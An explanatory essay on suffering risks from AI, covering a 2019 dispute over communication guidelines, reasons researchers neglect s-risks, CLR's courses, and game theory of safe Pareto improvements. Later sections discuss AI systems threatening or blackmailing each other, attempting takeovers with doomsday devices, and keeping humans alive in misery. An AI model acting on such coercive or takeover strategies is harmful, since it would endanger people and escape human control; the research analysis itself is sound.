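Knutsson says that Stefan Torges, a co-director of EAF, sent him the two documents and described them as a "coordinated effort" that meant promoting pessimism and s-risks less. In return, Torges expected more widely read works to take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already given input on material by 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by Ord. Knutsson also says EAF told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines.

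The dispute also involved Knutsson's academic work. Critics of negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, say it would require destroying the world to end all suffering. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson replied that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it could require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. After a journal accepted the paper, Torges asked Knutsson if he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. Another co-director told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from posting a question online about the paper if the question had used the "world destruction" framing.

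The paper also raises a problem for EAF's reasoning. If an optimist's theory can permit mass killing too, asking only pessimists to keep quiet seems arbitrary. Beckstead's guidelines partly answer this, since he asked writers on his side to discuss moral uncertainty and the dangers of acting alone, but he didn't ask them to say less about how good the future could be.

Other parts of the criticism are more speculative. Knutsson suspected that Beckstead wanted to suppress rival moral views, but he had no direct evidence of this and said he did not mean to ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines. Knutsson (2019) reported that November that when he asked Open Philanthropy whether there had been such a condition, a spokesperson replied only that it had nothing to add to the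 grant page. Torges also declined to answer, so it remains unclear whether the grant depended on the guidelines.

But Knutsson's case doesn't depend on a secret condition, because Open Philanthropy said publicly that it wanted the grant to change how EAF approached the long-term future. Funders often try to steer the people they fund, and EAF may well have agreed with the change, since it had already moved away from public moral advocacy. Knutsson's complaint about independent scholars was still reasonable, because EAF encouraged people it didn't employ to follow guidelines it had worked out with a funder, and did so before making them public.

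The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford apparently had misgivings too. In July 2019 Torges asked if he could tell Beckstead that Knutsson felt unable to endorse the guidelines because of his university post, "similar to GPI's reservations". GPI is not on Beckstead's list of endorsers.

### Unequal concessions

A commenter on EAF's review raised a different objection, arguing that people focused on extinction give up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, because almost everybody already thinks it would be terrible. EAF was asking more of suffering-focused writers, who would have to present arguments against their own moral views. The commenter accepted that this might still be a good deal for s-risk research, but thought it could be a loss for anyone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics.

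EAF replied that both documents asked for similar things, including attention to moral uncertainty and to arguments that mattered to the other side. It also thought balanced writing would persuade more people within effective altruism. Its recent workshops and early drafts had drawn far more engagement than its older writing on suffering-focused ethics, though it was less sure this would hold outside the movement. The commenter then partly agreed, saying that mentioning s-risks is a real concession from someone who expects happiness to vastly outweigh suffering, because that person might not otherwise bother with them.

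The two requests were still unequal, though less so than the commenter first feared. Beckstead asked writers to flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, but he didn't ask them to include the best arguments against those assumptions or say how many people accepted the opposing view, as EAF asked of its own side. Knutsson also understood EAF's guidelines to bind the people it employed or funded, whereas Beckstead presented his as recommendations.

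The Effective Altruism Foundation admitted that it hadn't sought feedback on the guidelines systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner. It made the guidelines public in December 2019, about nine months after the first draft.

### Whether the guidelines are still in use

EAF planned to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020 and said it might drop the guidelines if they worked badly. CLR, which had taken over the work by then, postponed the reassessment by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reported that CLR had extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, and planned a more thorough reassessment during that year.

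CLR reported no result from that reassessment in its review of 2022, and its Transparency page, last updated in October 2026, doesn't mention the guidelines. EAF has closed. The formal commitment has probably lapsed, though individual writers may still follow the advice. The status of Beckstead's document is less clear, because its last known revision dates from July 2019 and the endorsers set no end date.

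CLR remained cautious after 2019 and in one respect went further. EAF had worried mainly that people would conclude the future would be bad overall. In a footnote to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, CLR said that drawing attention to s-risks could itself be harmful, and that much of its research therefore remained unpublished. This is a concern about backfire risk, the chance that an attempt to reduce s-risks makes them more likely or worse.

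CLR acknowledged in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* that its care in communicating about s-risks limited the ways it could reach people. It planned to look into mass outreach within effective altruism, and expected the s-risk community to keep growing only slowly without it. By 2025, according to its *2025 Plans*, it focused mainly on relationships with AI safety researchers, leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. These groups could act on its research but include few beginners.

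### Did the guidelines keep s-risks out of courses?

The guidelines could have influenced AI safety courses. AGI Safety Fundamentals, which BlueDot's courses grew out of, started in 2021, while CLR was still committed to the guidelines. The course's organisers came from effective altruism and could easily have heard of them. But there is no known case of a course designer leaving out s-risks because of either document.

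Similar omissions predate the 2019 guidelines. Knutsson complained that reading lists in effective altruism had long favoured authors who wanted a large and flourishing future. In 2016 he suggested adding an essay on astronomical suffering to a list that a CEA employee was compiling. The employee said he had added it, but Knutsson couldn't find it there in 2018. The part of CEA's 2017 handbook on the long-term future had just two texts, one of them by Beckstead, and Knutsson considered the selection one-sided. These lists were not AI safety syllabi, but they show that organisers left the subject out even without the guidelines.

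Two of the endorsers now cover s-risks more than the AI safety courses do. CEA's introductory programme assigns Daniel's talk, and 80,000 Hours has a full profile of the problem. EAF had hoped for a change in this direction, and said in its 2019 review that it expected Beckstead's guidelines to improve how popular effective altruism material represented s-risks. It pointed to the 80,000 Hours job board as an early sign. CEA and 80,000 Hours might have covered the subject anyway, but endorsing the guidelines did not stop them from doing so.

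BlueDot's AGI Strategy course is harder to interpret. Its options on power concentration and gradual disempowerment cover futures that could go badly without human extinction, and its unit and reading titles don't mention s-risks. A cautious organiser following both sets of guidelines might produce roughly this syllabus, but so might an organiser who had never heard of them, since coups and loss of control are already common topics in AI policy.

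The guidelines may have had more effect on what material was available to teach. EAF encouraged researchers to write about practical work and to keep some documents private. Clifton's agenda was this kind of practical work, and AGI Safety Fundamentals assigned it without the preface that explained CLR's concern about suffering. But the preface was public, so CLR was hardly hiding its reasons.

Caution was only one reason so little work was published. EAF listed its failure to write up enough research among its mistakes of 2019, and much of what CLR held back in 2022 was unfinished. CLR has since put its *Beginner's guide* online for free, so a lack of suitable introductory reading can't explain why current courses leave s-risks out.

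## Why few AI safety researchers take up the subject

Many people in AI safety know about s-risks but choose to work on something else. Some think s-risks are too unlikely, and others doubt that anyone can do much about them yet. A 2023 forum thread lists these reasons and several more personal ones.

### The 2023 thread on "AI hell"

*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and its author asked the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author thought preventing s-risks from AI should take priority over alignment, and wanted to know why so few people agreed.

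The main argument was that s-risks should be easier to prevent. Alignment involves trying to give AI systems something like human values, which puts people in conflict with any AI that would rather keep other goals. The author expected s-risks to come mostly from conflict between AI systems, which wastes resources that both sides could have shared. Any fairly rational AI should therefore want a way to avoid such conflict. The author compared this to escrow, where a third party holds the payment so that two people can trade without trusting each other.

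One participant objected that if such methods exist, capable AI systems will find them without human help. Someone replied that there may be several reasonable ways to bargain, and two systems that favour different ones can still end up fighting. This is a decent answer, but it makes the problem harder than the author suggested, because somebody would have to get separately built systems to settle on the same method.

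The author also cared about suffering far more than most people do, and would accept a second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss. The author admitted that this ratio, roughly 1 to 300 million, changed a lot from one imagined case to another. The author guessed that only about a tenth as many people worked on s-risks as on alignment.

The thread put the chance of an s-risk by shortly after the arrival of superintelligence at 0.1 to 10 percent. The author thought it about 90 percent likely that several powerful AI systems would emerge at around the same time, and guessed that s-risks were 1 to 10 percent as likely as that. Multiplying the two gives 0.9 to 9 percent, a narrower range than the one published. The result depends mostly on the second number, for which the author had little evidence. A commenter pointed out that nobody can blackmail an AI that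 cares only about making paperclips by threatening torture. The author agreed that the danger came mainly from systems that are almost aligned, or at least appear to be.

### Distress, jobs and other personal reasons

The author suggested many of the answers, asked readers to add others, and invited votes on them. The answers and votes could not show how common each reason is among AI safety researchers, because everyone who took part had chosen to open a thread about AI hell. One participant also complained that readers of the Effective Altruism Forum often downvoted comments just because they disagreed with them.

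Some of the reasons were personal. A LessWrong commenter with deep psychological trauma related to pain found it frightening to think about s-risks for long, and wouldn't be surprised if a few alignment researchers avoided the subject for similar reasons. The post's author told people who find the topic too sad that the work is mostly writing papers and game-theory simulations, which makes it easy to keep suffering out of mind. That may well be true, but people have to think about suffering for a while before they choose the work.

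Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, adds that the subject is depressing enough to encourage wishful thinking. He also notes that some people are biased towards pessimism, and he doesn't know which bias is stronger.

Two other explanations also apply to extinction risks, so on their own they can't explain why s-risks get less attention. One commenter said that people are complacent about anything that doesn't affect them directly and immediately. Another described people who are convinced that AI is dangerous but have no realistic way into research, such as a nurse who would need a second degree. To explain the gap, there would also have to be a difference between the two fields, such as the number of jobs. 80,000 Hours does say it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities in s-risks than in its top priorities.

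Self-interest, which the author suggests as an explanation, does give researchers more reason to work on extinction than on s-risks. Extinction would kill people alive today, whereas the victims of the worst s-risks would probably be future beings, many of them digital.

### Are s-risks too unlikely?

80,000 Hours says it concentrates on extinction partly because outcomes worse than extinction are improbable. The Center on Long-Term Risk mostly agrees about the probabilities, and its beginner's guide says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

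The usual explanation is that very few goals would lead an AI to create suffering. One participant in the thread reasoned that a randomly chosen goal is very unlikely to produce either a wonderful or a terrible future, but that people are trying to bring about a wonderful one and hardly anyone wants a terrible one.

The best reply is that AI systems don't get their goals at random, and that an AI could cause suffering without wanting to, for example by carrying out a threat. People might also want to cause suffering. Another participant saw no realistic way for an AI to become motivated to cause suffering, but expected human sadists to torture digital minds for fun, running many victims at once and at great speed. This participant ranked s-risks as their second-highest priority.

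*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, another forum post, reverses the argument about narrow targets, arguing that there is a vast range of futures in which people survive without flourishing. For example, an AI could obey a command to keep humans alive while making their lives unbearable. But a vast range of possible futures can still have a low total probability. Many of these futures would also be bleak but contain far too little suffering to count as s-risks.

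The 2023 thread offers no answer to a more psychological version of the objection, which is that people may find it hard to devote themselves to preventing something they don't expect to happen, however bad it would be.

### How bad an unlikely s-risk has to be

A hypothetical example shows when a less likely s-risk deserves as much effort as extinction. Suppose extinction has a probability p of 10 percent, an s-risk has a probability q of 0.1 percent, and the s-risk would be k times as bad as extinction.

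A project that removes a hundredth of the extinction risk (p) lowers it from 10 to 9.9 percent, which is worth 0.001. A project that removes a hundredth of the s-risk (q) lowers it from 0.1 to 0.099 percent, which is worth 0.00001 × k, where k is how many times worse the s-risk outcome is than extinction. The two projects are equally valuable when k = p/q = 100.

Whether 100 is a high bar depends on a person's moral views. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might value a good future at +1, extinction at 0, and an equally large future of equally intense suffering at −1. Compared with the good future, extinction loses 1 and the s-risk loses 2, so k is only 2 and extinction is by far the higher priority. For k to equal 100, the bad future would have to be worth −99. That could happen if it contained far more suffering than the good future contained happiness, or if the person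 gave suffering much more weight. For someone who expects the future to be worth very little, extinction loses very little, so k could be enormous.

Tractability can change the answer as much as probability does. If a year's work on extinction risk removes a fraction a of that risk, and a year's work on s-risk removes a fraction b, the break-even point is k = (p/q) × (a/b).

| Change to the example | Break-even k |
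|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| S-risk work removes ten times as large a fraction of its risk | 10 |
| S-risk work removes a tenth as large a fraction | 1,000 |
| S-risk work has a 40 percent chance of doing as much harm as it would have done good | 500 |
| The s-risk has a probability of 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The small number of people in the field could justify the second row. If the value of an extra researcher falls in proportion to the number already at work, someone joining a field a tenth the size would contribute ten times as much. But this assumes that the small field has good projects for newcomers to work on. If nobody yet knows what to do about s-risks, an extra researcher might achieve less than they would in alignment, which would make the third row more realistic. In the fourth row, a 50 percent chance of backfiring would make the work worthless on average, however bad s-risks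 are.

The thread's author rated work on s-risks 10¹² times better than other work on existential risk, based on scale, tractability and neglectedness but not probability. Few people would accept that estimate, which is so far from the break-even point that it hardly matters whether s-risks are ten or a thousand times less likely than extinction.

### Newer views on the probability of extinction

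In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observed that people who care about the very long-term future had come to focus less on extinction and more on dangers that humanity would probably survive, such as an extreme concentration of power. She thought this was partly because alignment had turned out to be more promising than some people expected. She also suspected social causes, including that a power grab seems plausible to more people than extinction does.

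In a comment on Hutchinson's post, William MacAskill estimated a less than 1 percent chance that some event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He expects humanity to survive in most cases where AI takes control, because an AI could keep some people alive using negligible resources. Another commenter found the arguments that humanity would go extinct after an AI takeover quite compelling. Replacing 10 percent with 1 percent in the example above lowers the break-even k from 100 to 10.

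That lowers the bar for s-risks without making them more likely. MacAskill also put the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50 percent, but most such events would not be s-risks. A future under a dull and selfish government could lose much of its potential value without containing vast suffering. But one reason he gives for expecting humans to survive is that an AI might keep them alive to experiment on them.

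The shift away from extinction has not obviously drawn more attention to s-risks. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a summit on existential security in February 2026 and stressed how small the sample was. Of nine areas of work, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first and misaligned AI second. S-risks were not one of the nine, although the wellbeing and rights of AI systems came seventh. The 80,000 Hours website similarly lists extreme power concentration as a "core problem" and s-risks as an "emerging priority".

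Attention has therefore moved towards futures in which people survive, but mainly towards who would hold power in them. 80,000 Hours' guess about s-risks predates most of this discussion, as it comes from a profile Benjamin Hilton wrote in 2022.

### Does the case depend on unusual moral views?

The thread's author suspected that some people avoid s-risks because they think the subject is only for negative utilitarians. A person can care about suffering and many other things, but it is harder to explain why someone with ordinary values should put s-risks ahead of other problems.

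Baumann breaks the case for focusing on suffering risks into three claims: the long-term future should come first, preventing suffering should take priority over other ways to improve that future, and the best way to prevent suffering is to avoid the worst outcomes. He points out that the second claim is partly empirical. If a moral catastrophe looks likely enough, even people who value happiness as much as preventing suffering may find that preventing the catastrophe is the most good they can do.

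Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on s-risks, offered two more arguments in 2023. The first is that parents who want many children should take reasonable care that none of them ends up miserable, and people who want a huge and flourishing future arguably have a similar duty to those who will live in it. The second is that it may be easier to fill a future with terrible lives than with good ones, because a good life needs freedom and some contact with reality, among other things, while a terrible life can be repetitive and solitary. If so, the worst futures could be worse than the best ones are good, which would raise k even for people who don't start out focused on suffering.

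Baumann accepts only moderate versions of his three claims. He concludes that more work on s-risks would be valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. This is much easier to believe than a factor of 10¹², but it gives an alignment researcher with a good project little reason to switch to s-risks.

### Speculation and backfire

Gloor admitted that research on s-risks began in a peculiar way. He and others started with the kind of outcome that would be worst by their own values and then studied whether it could happen, whereas people usually notice a problem and then look for a solution. People who search for ways a disaster might occur tend to find some, and can easily become too confident in them. S-risk researchers also have to predict what the world will be like after advanced AI has transformed it, which is well beyond what forecasting research has shown people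 can do.

He answered that agents keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change. If people can influence the goals of the first very powerful AI systems, they may not need to foresee the situations those systems will face. CLR makes a similar point about states of the world that would last a very long time once they began. It is enough to foresee which of these states the world is heading for, although judging which carry more risk of suffering might still be very hard.

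Hutchinson gives a reason to prefer work on preventing extinction. She has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade, often within years, but preventing extinction seems a clear exception. AI might make other outcomes permanent too, for instance by keeping a dictator alive forever, but rapid technological change could also end such regimes. She isn't sure how far to trust her intuition about such an unfamiliar world. For someone who does trust it, this may be the strongest reason not to work on s-risks, because it would hold even if they were fairly likely.

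Work on s-risks could also make things worse. In the thread, one person warned that publishing game-theory simulations might be dangerous and that nobody should do it unilaterally. Another agreed, and wondered what would happen if an AI learned from the research during training. It might get better at avoiding conflict but still have to deal with systems that had not learned to do so. CLR gives the example of persuading people to care about more kinds of minds. A civilisation that valued those minds might create many more of them, and some might have miserable lives.

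CLR says targeted projects are generally less likely to backfire because they change fewer things at once. But each relies on one account of how an s-risk would come about, which may be wrong. Gloor's general advice about side effects is to go ahead with useful work and add specific measures to contain the harm. He thought this was most likely to be right if those measures would work when needed and further study of the side effects would teach people little, but the second condition is hard to meet in such a young field.

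### Does alignment work already cover s-risks?

Gloor had sometimes heard people say that separate work on s-risks was unnecessary because alignment already reduced them efficiently. One participant in the thread, who was quite concerned about s-risks, thought both problems called for similar insights. 80,000 Hours is more sceptical and says that only some of the AI safety work it recommends is directly relevant to s-risks. Its examples are research on how AI systems interact and on preventing design mistakes from having extremely bad results.

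Gloor accepted that the two kinds of research take similar skills but denied that one is part of the other. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still try to make the failure less terrible, for example by keeping spiteful motives out of AI systems. Designers could also try to make sure that no small error changes an AI's goal into one that leads to something worse than extinction.

He also thought it was hard to tell whether an extra alignment researcher makes s-risks more or less likely, partly because AI companies would try to align their systems anyway. He expected any effect to be smaller than that of work aimed directly at s-risks. He therefore suggested that people who care about the long-term future support both kinds of work, to make alignment more likely to succeed and to reduce s-risks.

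If the skills are similar, alignment researchers might be better placed to do this work than the people who first took it up. Gloor argued that some of them were. The early s-risk researchers had come to the subject because of their moral views rather than expertise in machine learning, but the most promising ways to prevent s-risks often require understanding how AI systems work and how companies train them. CLR had begun to work with language models by then, but Gloor still saw a significant gap in expertise.

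He was addressing alignment researchers who regularly think about the big picture, including how the future might unfold and how their own work would help, rather than specialists who have lost interest in such questions. Even for them, taking up the work would depend on what they would have to give up, whether they thought it was tractable, and how much s-risks mattered on their own moral views. He thought those who had already considered s-risks and had concrete ideas almost certainly had an advantage.

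Gloor's request was also modest. He thought it might be too early to know what the most powerful AI systems would look like, so he mainly wanted researchers to watch for promising opportunities and to contact him or Stefan Torges at CLR. Most alignment researchers could do this while continuing their current work. The thread's author also wanted people well suited to alignment research to continue with it, and hoped that s-risk research would recruit from outside both fields. But Gloor's argument is easier to accept because it relies less on a strong view about suffering or a high estimate of the risk.

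### Reasons not to teach s-risks

Even a good reason not to work on s-risks may not justify leaving them out of a course. An alignment researcher can decide that somebody else is better suited to the work, but a course organiser doesn't know in advance which participants would be suited to it. Gloor's argument makes teaching s-risks more important, because people can't look out for ways to reduce them if they have never heard of them, and the people he had in mind are the sort who take AI safety courses.

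The objection that s-risks are improbable is weaker against a short reading than against a career in the subject. If 1,000 participants each spend 20 minutes on an introduction to s-risks, they spend about 333 hours in total, or roughly two months of one person's working time. The reading could easily be worth that time if it leads one well-suited person to spend a year on the subject and they do more good that year than they would have done otherwise. An organiser who thinks s-risk research achieves nothing would still have reason to use the time for something else.

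Moral disagreement is also a weak objection, at least in a course that asks participants to decide for themselves which problems matter most. The organiser could present the break-even calculation without choosing a value for k.

Other reasons do apply to teaching as well as research. Organisers may worry about publicity, as the Effective Altruism Foundation did in 2019. They also can't know who in a group will find the subject distressing, although making the reading optional and describing it clearly would help. A course that tries to get people into jobs has less reason to cover a field with few openings.

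Suitable material can also be hard to find. A 16-year-old in the thread had read essays on s-risks by CLR and several other writers, and found them too hard and theoretical. He still wanted to know how likely AI is to become able to suffer, and how AI could cause astronomical suffering if it never does. Someone gave him a few pointers, but thought he would hear the most convincing arguments by talking to people at CLR and similar organisations.

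## CLR's reading courses and what they teach

People who want to discuss s-risks with CLR's staff can apply for one of its online reading courses. The courses cover only the problems CLR works on, so their topics have changed as its research has. In 2026 CLR offered two rounds of a general course and added a more technical one on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), its main idea for making conflict between AI systems less harmful.

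### From a fellowship to the Fundamentals Program

CLR's first course was the S-risk Introductory Fellowship. CLR announced a second round for early 2024 in *2024 S-risk Intro Fellowship*. It was to last six weeks and take three to five hours a week. Participants read on their own, then met in small groups for an hour on Zoom, sometimes with the researcher whose work they had just read about. In the last week, each group chose its own topic from a list. According to CLR's *S-risk Introductory Fellowship* page, the course was for effective altruists who were at least seriously considering a career in s-risks and had spent less than ten hours talking to CLR's staff.

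The fellowship concentrated on conflict between advanced AI systems and on malevolent actors. A commenter asked why it focused on these, when another website ranked near misses among the most likely s-risks from AI. CLR replied that near misses were, in its best guess, significantly less likely than other s-risks of comparable scale. Participants were therefore learning CLR's ranking of s-risks, and others who study the subject rank them differently.

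In November 2024 CLR replaced the fellowship with two programmes. *Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars* (Faville, 2024) describes both. The Foundations Course had four weekly sessions. The S-Risk Seminars were for people who had finished the course or already knew as much, and would probably cover AI governance, malevolence and fanaticism, the game theory of AI conflict, and how to reason about s-risks. CLR had not yet decided whether a seminar would last several weeks or a few intensive days.

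CLR expected to repeat the Foundations Course in spring 2025. At some point it changed the *CLR Foundations Course* page to say it had no near-term plans for another round, so some people may have waited many months for a place. The course returned in January 2026 as the Fundamentals Program, which CLR introduced in *Announcing the CLR Fundamentals Program*.

| Course | Dates | Length | Weekly time | Topics |
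|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-risk Introductory Fellowship, second round | Early 2024 | 6 weeks | 3–5 hours | AI conflict, malevolent actors |
| Foundations Course | December 2024 to January 2025 | 4 weeks, plus a break | Not announced | Multi-agent AI safety, AI governance, epistemology, malevolent or fanatical actors, macrostrategy |
| Fundamentals Program | 25 January to 1 March 2026 | 5 weeks | About 5 hours | Model personas, macrostrategy, SPIs, multi-agent AI safety, and the other Foundations topics |
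| SPI Fundamentals Program | 3 to 28 August 2026 | 4 weeks | 5–7 hours | Bargaining, AI conflict, SPIs |
| Fundamentals Program | 20 November to 21 December 2026 | About 4 weeks | About 5 hours | As in January |

Macrostrategy here means identifying which s-risks matter most and what would reduce them, and epistemology means working out how to form beliefs about a future nobody can observe. The 2024 course covered both, and the main addition in 2026 was research on model personas. Malevolent people, one of the two main topics of the early fellowship, now come last in the list, among "other relevant areas". Malice probably still gets a good deal of attention, because CLR's work on personas is partly about how AI models acquire malicious traits.

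CLR doesn't publish a reading list for the Fundamentals Program, so the order of the topics is only a rough guide to how much time each gets.

### A second step for people already interested

The autumn 2026 round was still running in early December. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundamentals Program* page, the course was most useful for people interested in CLR's priority areas who were seriously considering making s-risks a priority in their careers. CLR also welcomed people in fields such as AI governance and alignment who wanted to reduce s-risks through their existing work. This second group resembles the alignment researchers whom Gloor hoped to interest in 2023.

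CLR says that some familiarity with debates about AI safety will help. It refers people who want to learn about existential risks from AI to BlueDot, and people who want a wider view of s-risks to the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which also runs courses on the subject. CLR can then spend the twenty or so hours of its course on its own research, without explaining alignment first.

This makes the Fundamentals Program a second step, suited to someone who has learned about AI safety and s-risks separately and now wants to know what CLR does about s-risks. But BlueDot's unit and reading titles don't mention s-risks, so people who follow the recommended order and start with BlueDot could easily finish without a reason to return to CLR. Those who do return have usually heard of s-risks elsewhere, such as from effective altruism's introductory programme or a friend.

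This is a sensible way for a small organisation to teach. CLR's researchers have limited time for discussion groups, and an hour with someone who already wants to work on s-risks is more likely to lead to research than an hour with someone who has never heard of them. But the course can do very little to get more people interested in s-risks.

### The course on safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program* had a different entry requirement. On the program's page, CLR asked for basic knowledge of AI safety and game theory but didn't require previous contact with its research, and it suggested that people from economics, mathematics, philosophy or theoretical physics might do well. The words "suffering" and "s-risk" don't appear in the announcement. As with Clifton's agenda in the old AGI Safety Fundamentals course, someone could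 be interested in this work because they wanted to prevent wars between AI systems, without any particular view about suffering.

Each week had readings, short exercises, online discussion and office hours with Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads CLR's work on SPIs. CLR named two of the readings because they were the most mathematical: a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and two colleagues, and the first four sections of a 2021 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. By the end, participants were supposed to be able to explain why intelligent agents can fail to reach a deal, how the main kinds of SPI work, and what might stop an agent from wanting one. In the last week they chose between a conceptual stream, on questions such as whether the 2024 paper's assumptions are reasonable, and an empirical stream, on how to test language models.

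Participants could then do a paid project from 31 August to 4 September. They might propose a new test for language models or criticise SPI research that a language model had written.

CLR planned to hire researchers for this work, and wrote in its summer update that the course "doubles as a fit test". The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people were working on SPIs, so one full-time hire would increase the total by 40 percent. A reader of *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program* was impressed that such a small field had a course at all. DiGiovanni, one of the few people doing the research, gave up some of his time to hold office hours. But an employer should learn much more from a month of exercises followed by a week of paid work than from an application form, and participants can find out whether they enjoy this kind of thinking before they change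 careers for it.

### How a safe Pareto improvement works

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to bargaining that has this effect no matter how the parties would have bargained without it.

Two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units of computing power. Each can demand 60 units or 40. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they split the leftover 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight, and the damage leaves each with −100. In this table, A's result comes first.

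| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | −100, −100 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each AI would rather demand 60 if it expects the other to settle for 40, and settle for 40 if it expects the other to demand 60. So there are two stable outcomes, and A and B each prefer the one in which they get 60. Being clever doesn't settle which outcome they reach, because each AI's best choice depends on what the other does.

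DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how even very capable AIs could end up in the worst box. Suppose each builds a successor bound to demand 60 percent of a resource, and each needs time to check what the other has built. Both may discover the clash too late to change anything. They could have added a clause telling the successor to back down if the other side had made the same commitment. But an AI known to back down invites high demands, so each may prefer a successor that never does.

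Now suppose that A and B both commit to a new rule before they bargain. They will make the same demands they would have made anyway, but if both demand 60, they won't fight. Each will take 20 units, and they will leave the other 60 unused.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 20, 20 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Only one box has changed, and both AIs prefer the new result there. If the chance of a clash is c, the rule is worth 120 × c units to each AI, which is 30 units at a 25 percent chance and 1.2 units at a 1 percent chance. If they were never going to clash, the rule makes no difference. The improvement is called "safe" because neither AI has to estimate c to see that the rule can't hurt it.

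*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), which the course assigns, gives a general definition of an SPI. Let p be the pair of programs that A and B would use, where a program is a set of instructions that can depend on the other side's program. Let U(p) be the resulting payoffs. A transformation f, which turns each program into a new one, is an SPI if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for both players and every possible p, with at least one player doing strictly better for some p. In the example, f keeps the demands and replaces the fight.

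A and B don't have to agree on what would be fair, whereas many other proposals for avoiding conflict require such agreement. DiGiovanni also thinks SPIs are less likely to backfire than some other ways of reducing conflict. An AI taught to demand less could be exploited, and one taught to demand more could get into fights, but this kind of SPI doesn't change what the AI demands.

The definition counts only the payoffs of the AIs doing the bargaining, which limits its usefulness for s-risks. If the fight would have involved creating suffering minds to carry out a threat, avoiding it also prevents that suffering. But two AIs that didn't care about suffering could in principle choose a fallback that suited them both and was no better for anyone else.

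### Keeping the demands the same

The rule only works if the AIs keep bargaining as if a clash would be terrible. In the original game, demanding 60 is better for A only if the chance of B demanding 60 is below 1 in 15. Once A knows that a clash will leave it with 20 units instead of −100, demanding 60 is better whenever that chance is below 1 in 3. B can reason the same way. If the two would otherwise split the resource evenly, the milder fallback could tempt both to demand 60, and each would get 20 instead of 50.

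A less harmful fallback increases the temptation to demand more. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery for it, with each side as likely to win as it would have been in the war. If A and B were evenly matched and incompatible demands led to a lottery for all 100 units, each would get 50 on average from the lottery. Demanding 60 would then be better than settling for 40, whatever the other side did.

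*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) deals with this by having representatives do the bargaining. In its example, two countries want the same desert, which has oil under it, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to claim it. If both send armies, they go to war and each country loses 3. The two parliaments could instead order their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. Such a clash would actually give each country a payoff of 1.

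The representatives now face a game with the same structure as the old one, so they should play it in the same way. If they would both have sent armies, they will both make unarmed claims, and the countries get 1 each instead of −3. The only assumptions the proof makes about the representatives are that they never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament's order must also apply only if the other parliament gives the matching order. Otherwise a country that kept its army at home could be invaded and lose 5.

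A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Oesterheld came up with it at CLR in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page. An AI's designers could give it a strong dislike of something harmless, such as a string of digits appearing on a screen. If the AI gives in to threats about the digits just as readily as to threats of torture, and the digits are slightly easier to display than torture is to carry out, a blackmailer should prefer to threaten to display the digits, so nobody suffers if the AI refuses and the blackmailer follows through.

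In a third version, renegotiation, the AIs look for a better outcome only after their demands have clashed. DiGiovanni imagines A demanding half the say over the values of a future superintelligence, while B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, both still make these demands, but when the demands clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The resulting fight could well be terrible, but it is better for both than the end of the world.

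### Why an AI might turn one down

An AI can see that an SPI would benefit everyone and still not want to be the one that offers it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes a 2026 post that gives three reasons for this.

One problem is the temptation to raise demands. If B suspects that A is asking for 60 only because clashes have become less damaging, B may refuse to take part. A could promise to demand the same amount whether or not B joins. DiGiovanni isn't sure that this is enough, because A might have chosen its high demand on the assumption that B would join. A stricter promise would be to demand only what A would have demanded if it had known beforehand that B would refuse. SPI researchers have not settled which promise is necessary, and the stricter one would probably need more careful planning during AI development.

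An AI might also refuse to join the arrangement in order to look aggressive. If A has shown that it wants to avoid a fight, B may stay out and demand 60, hoping to frighten A into taking 40.

The last problem is that there can be many SPIs, and the AIs may disagree about which to use, which recreates the bargaining problem in a smaller form. A might accept only a fallback that gives it 35 units and B 20, while B insists on the reverse. Either fallback is far better for both than the −100 each gets from fighting, but if neither gives way, they still fight.

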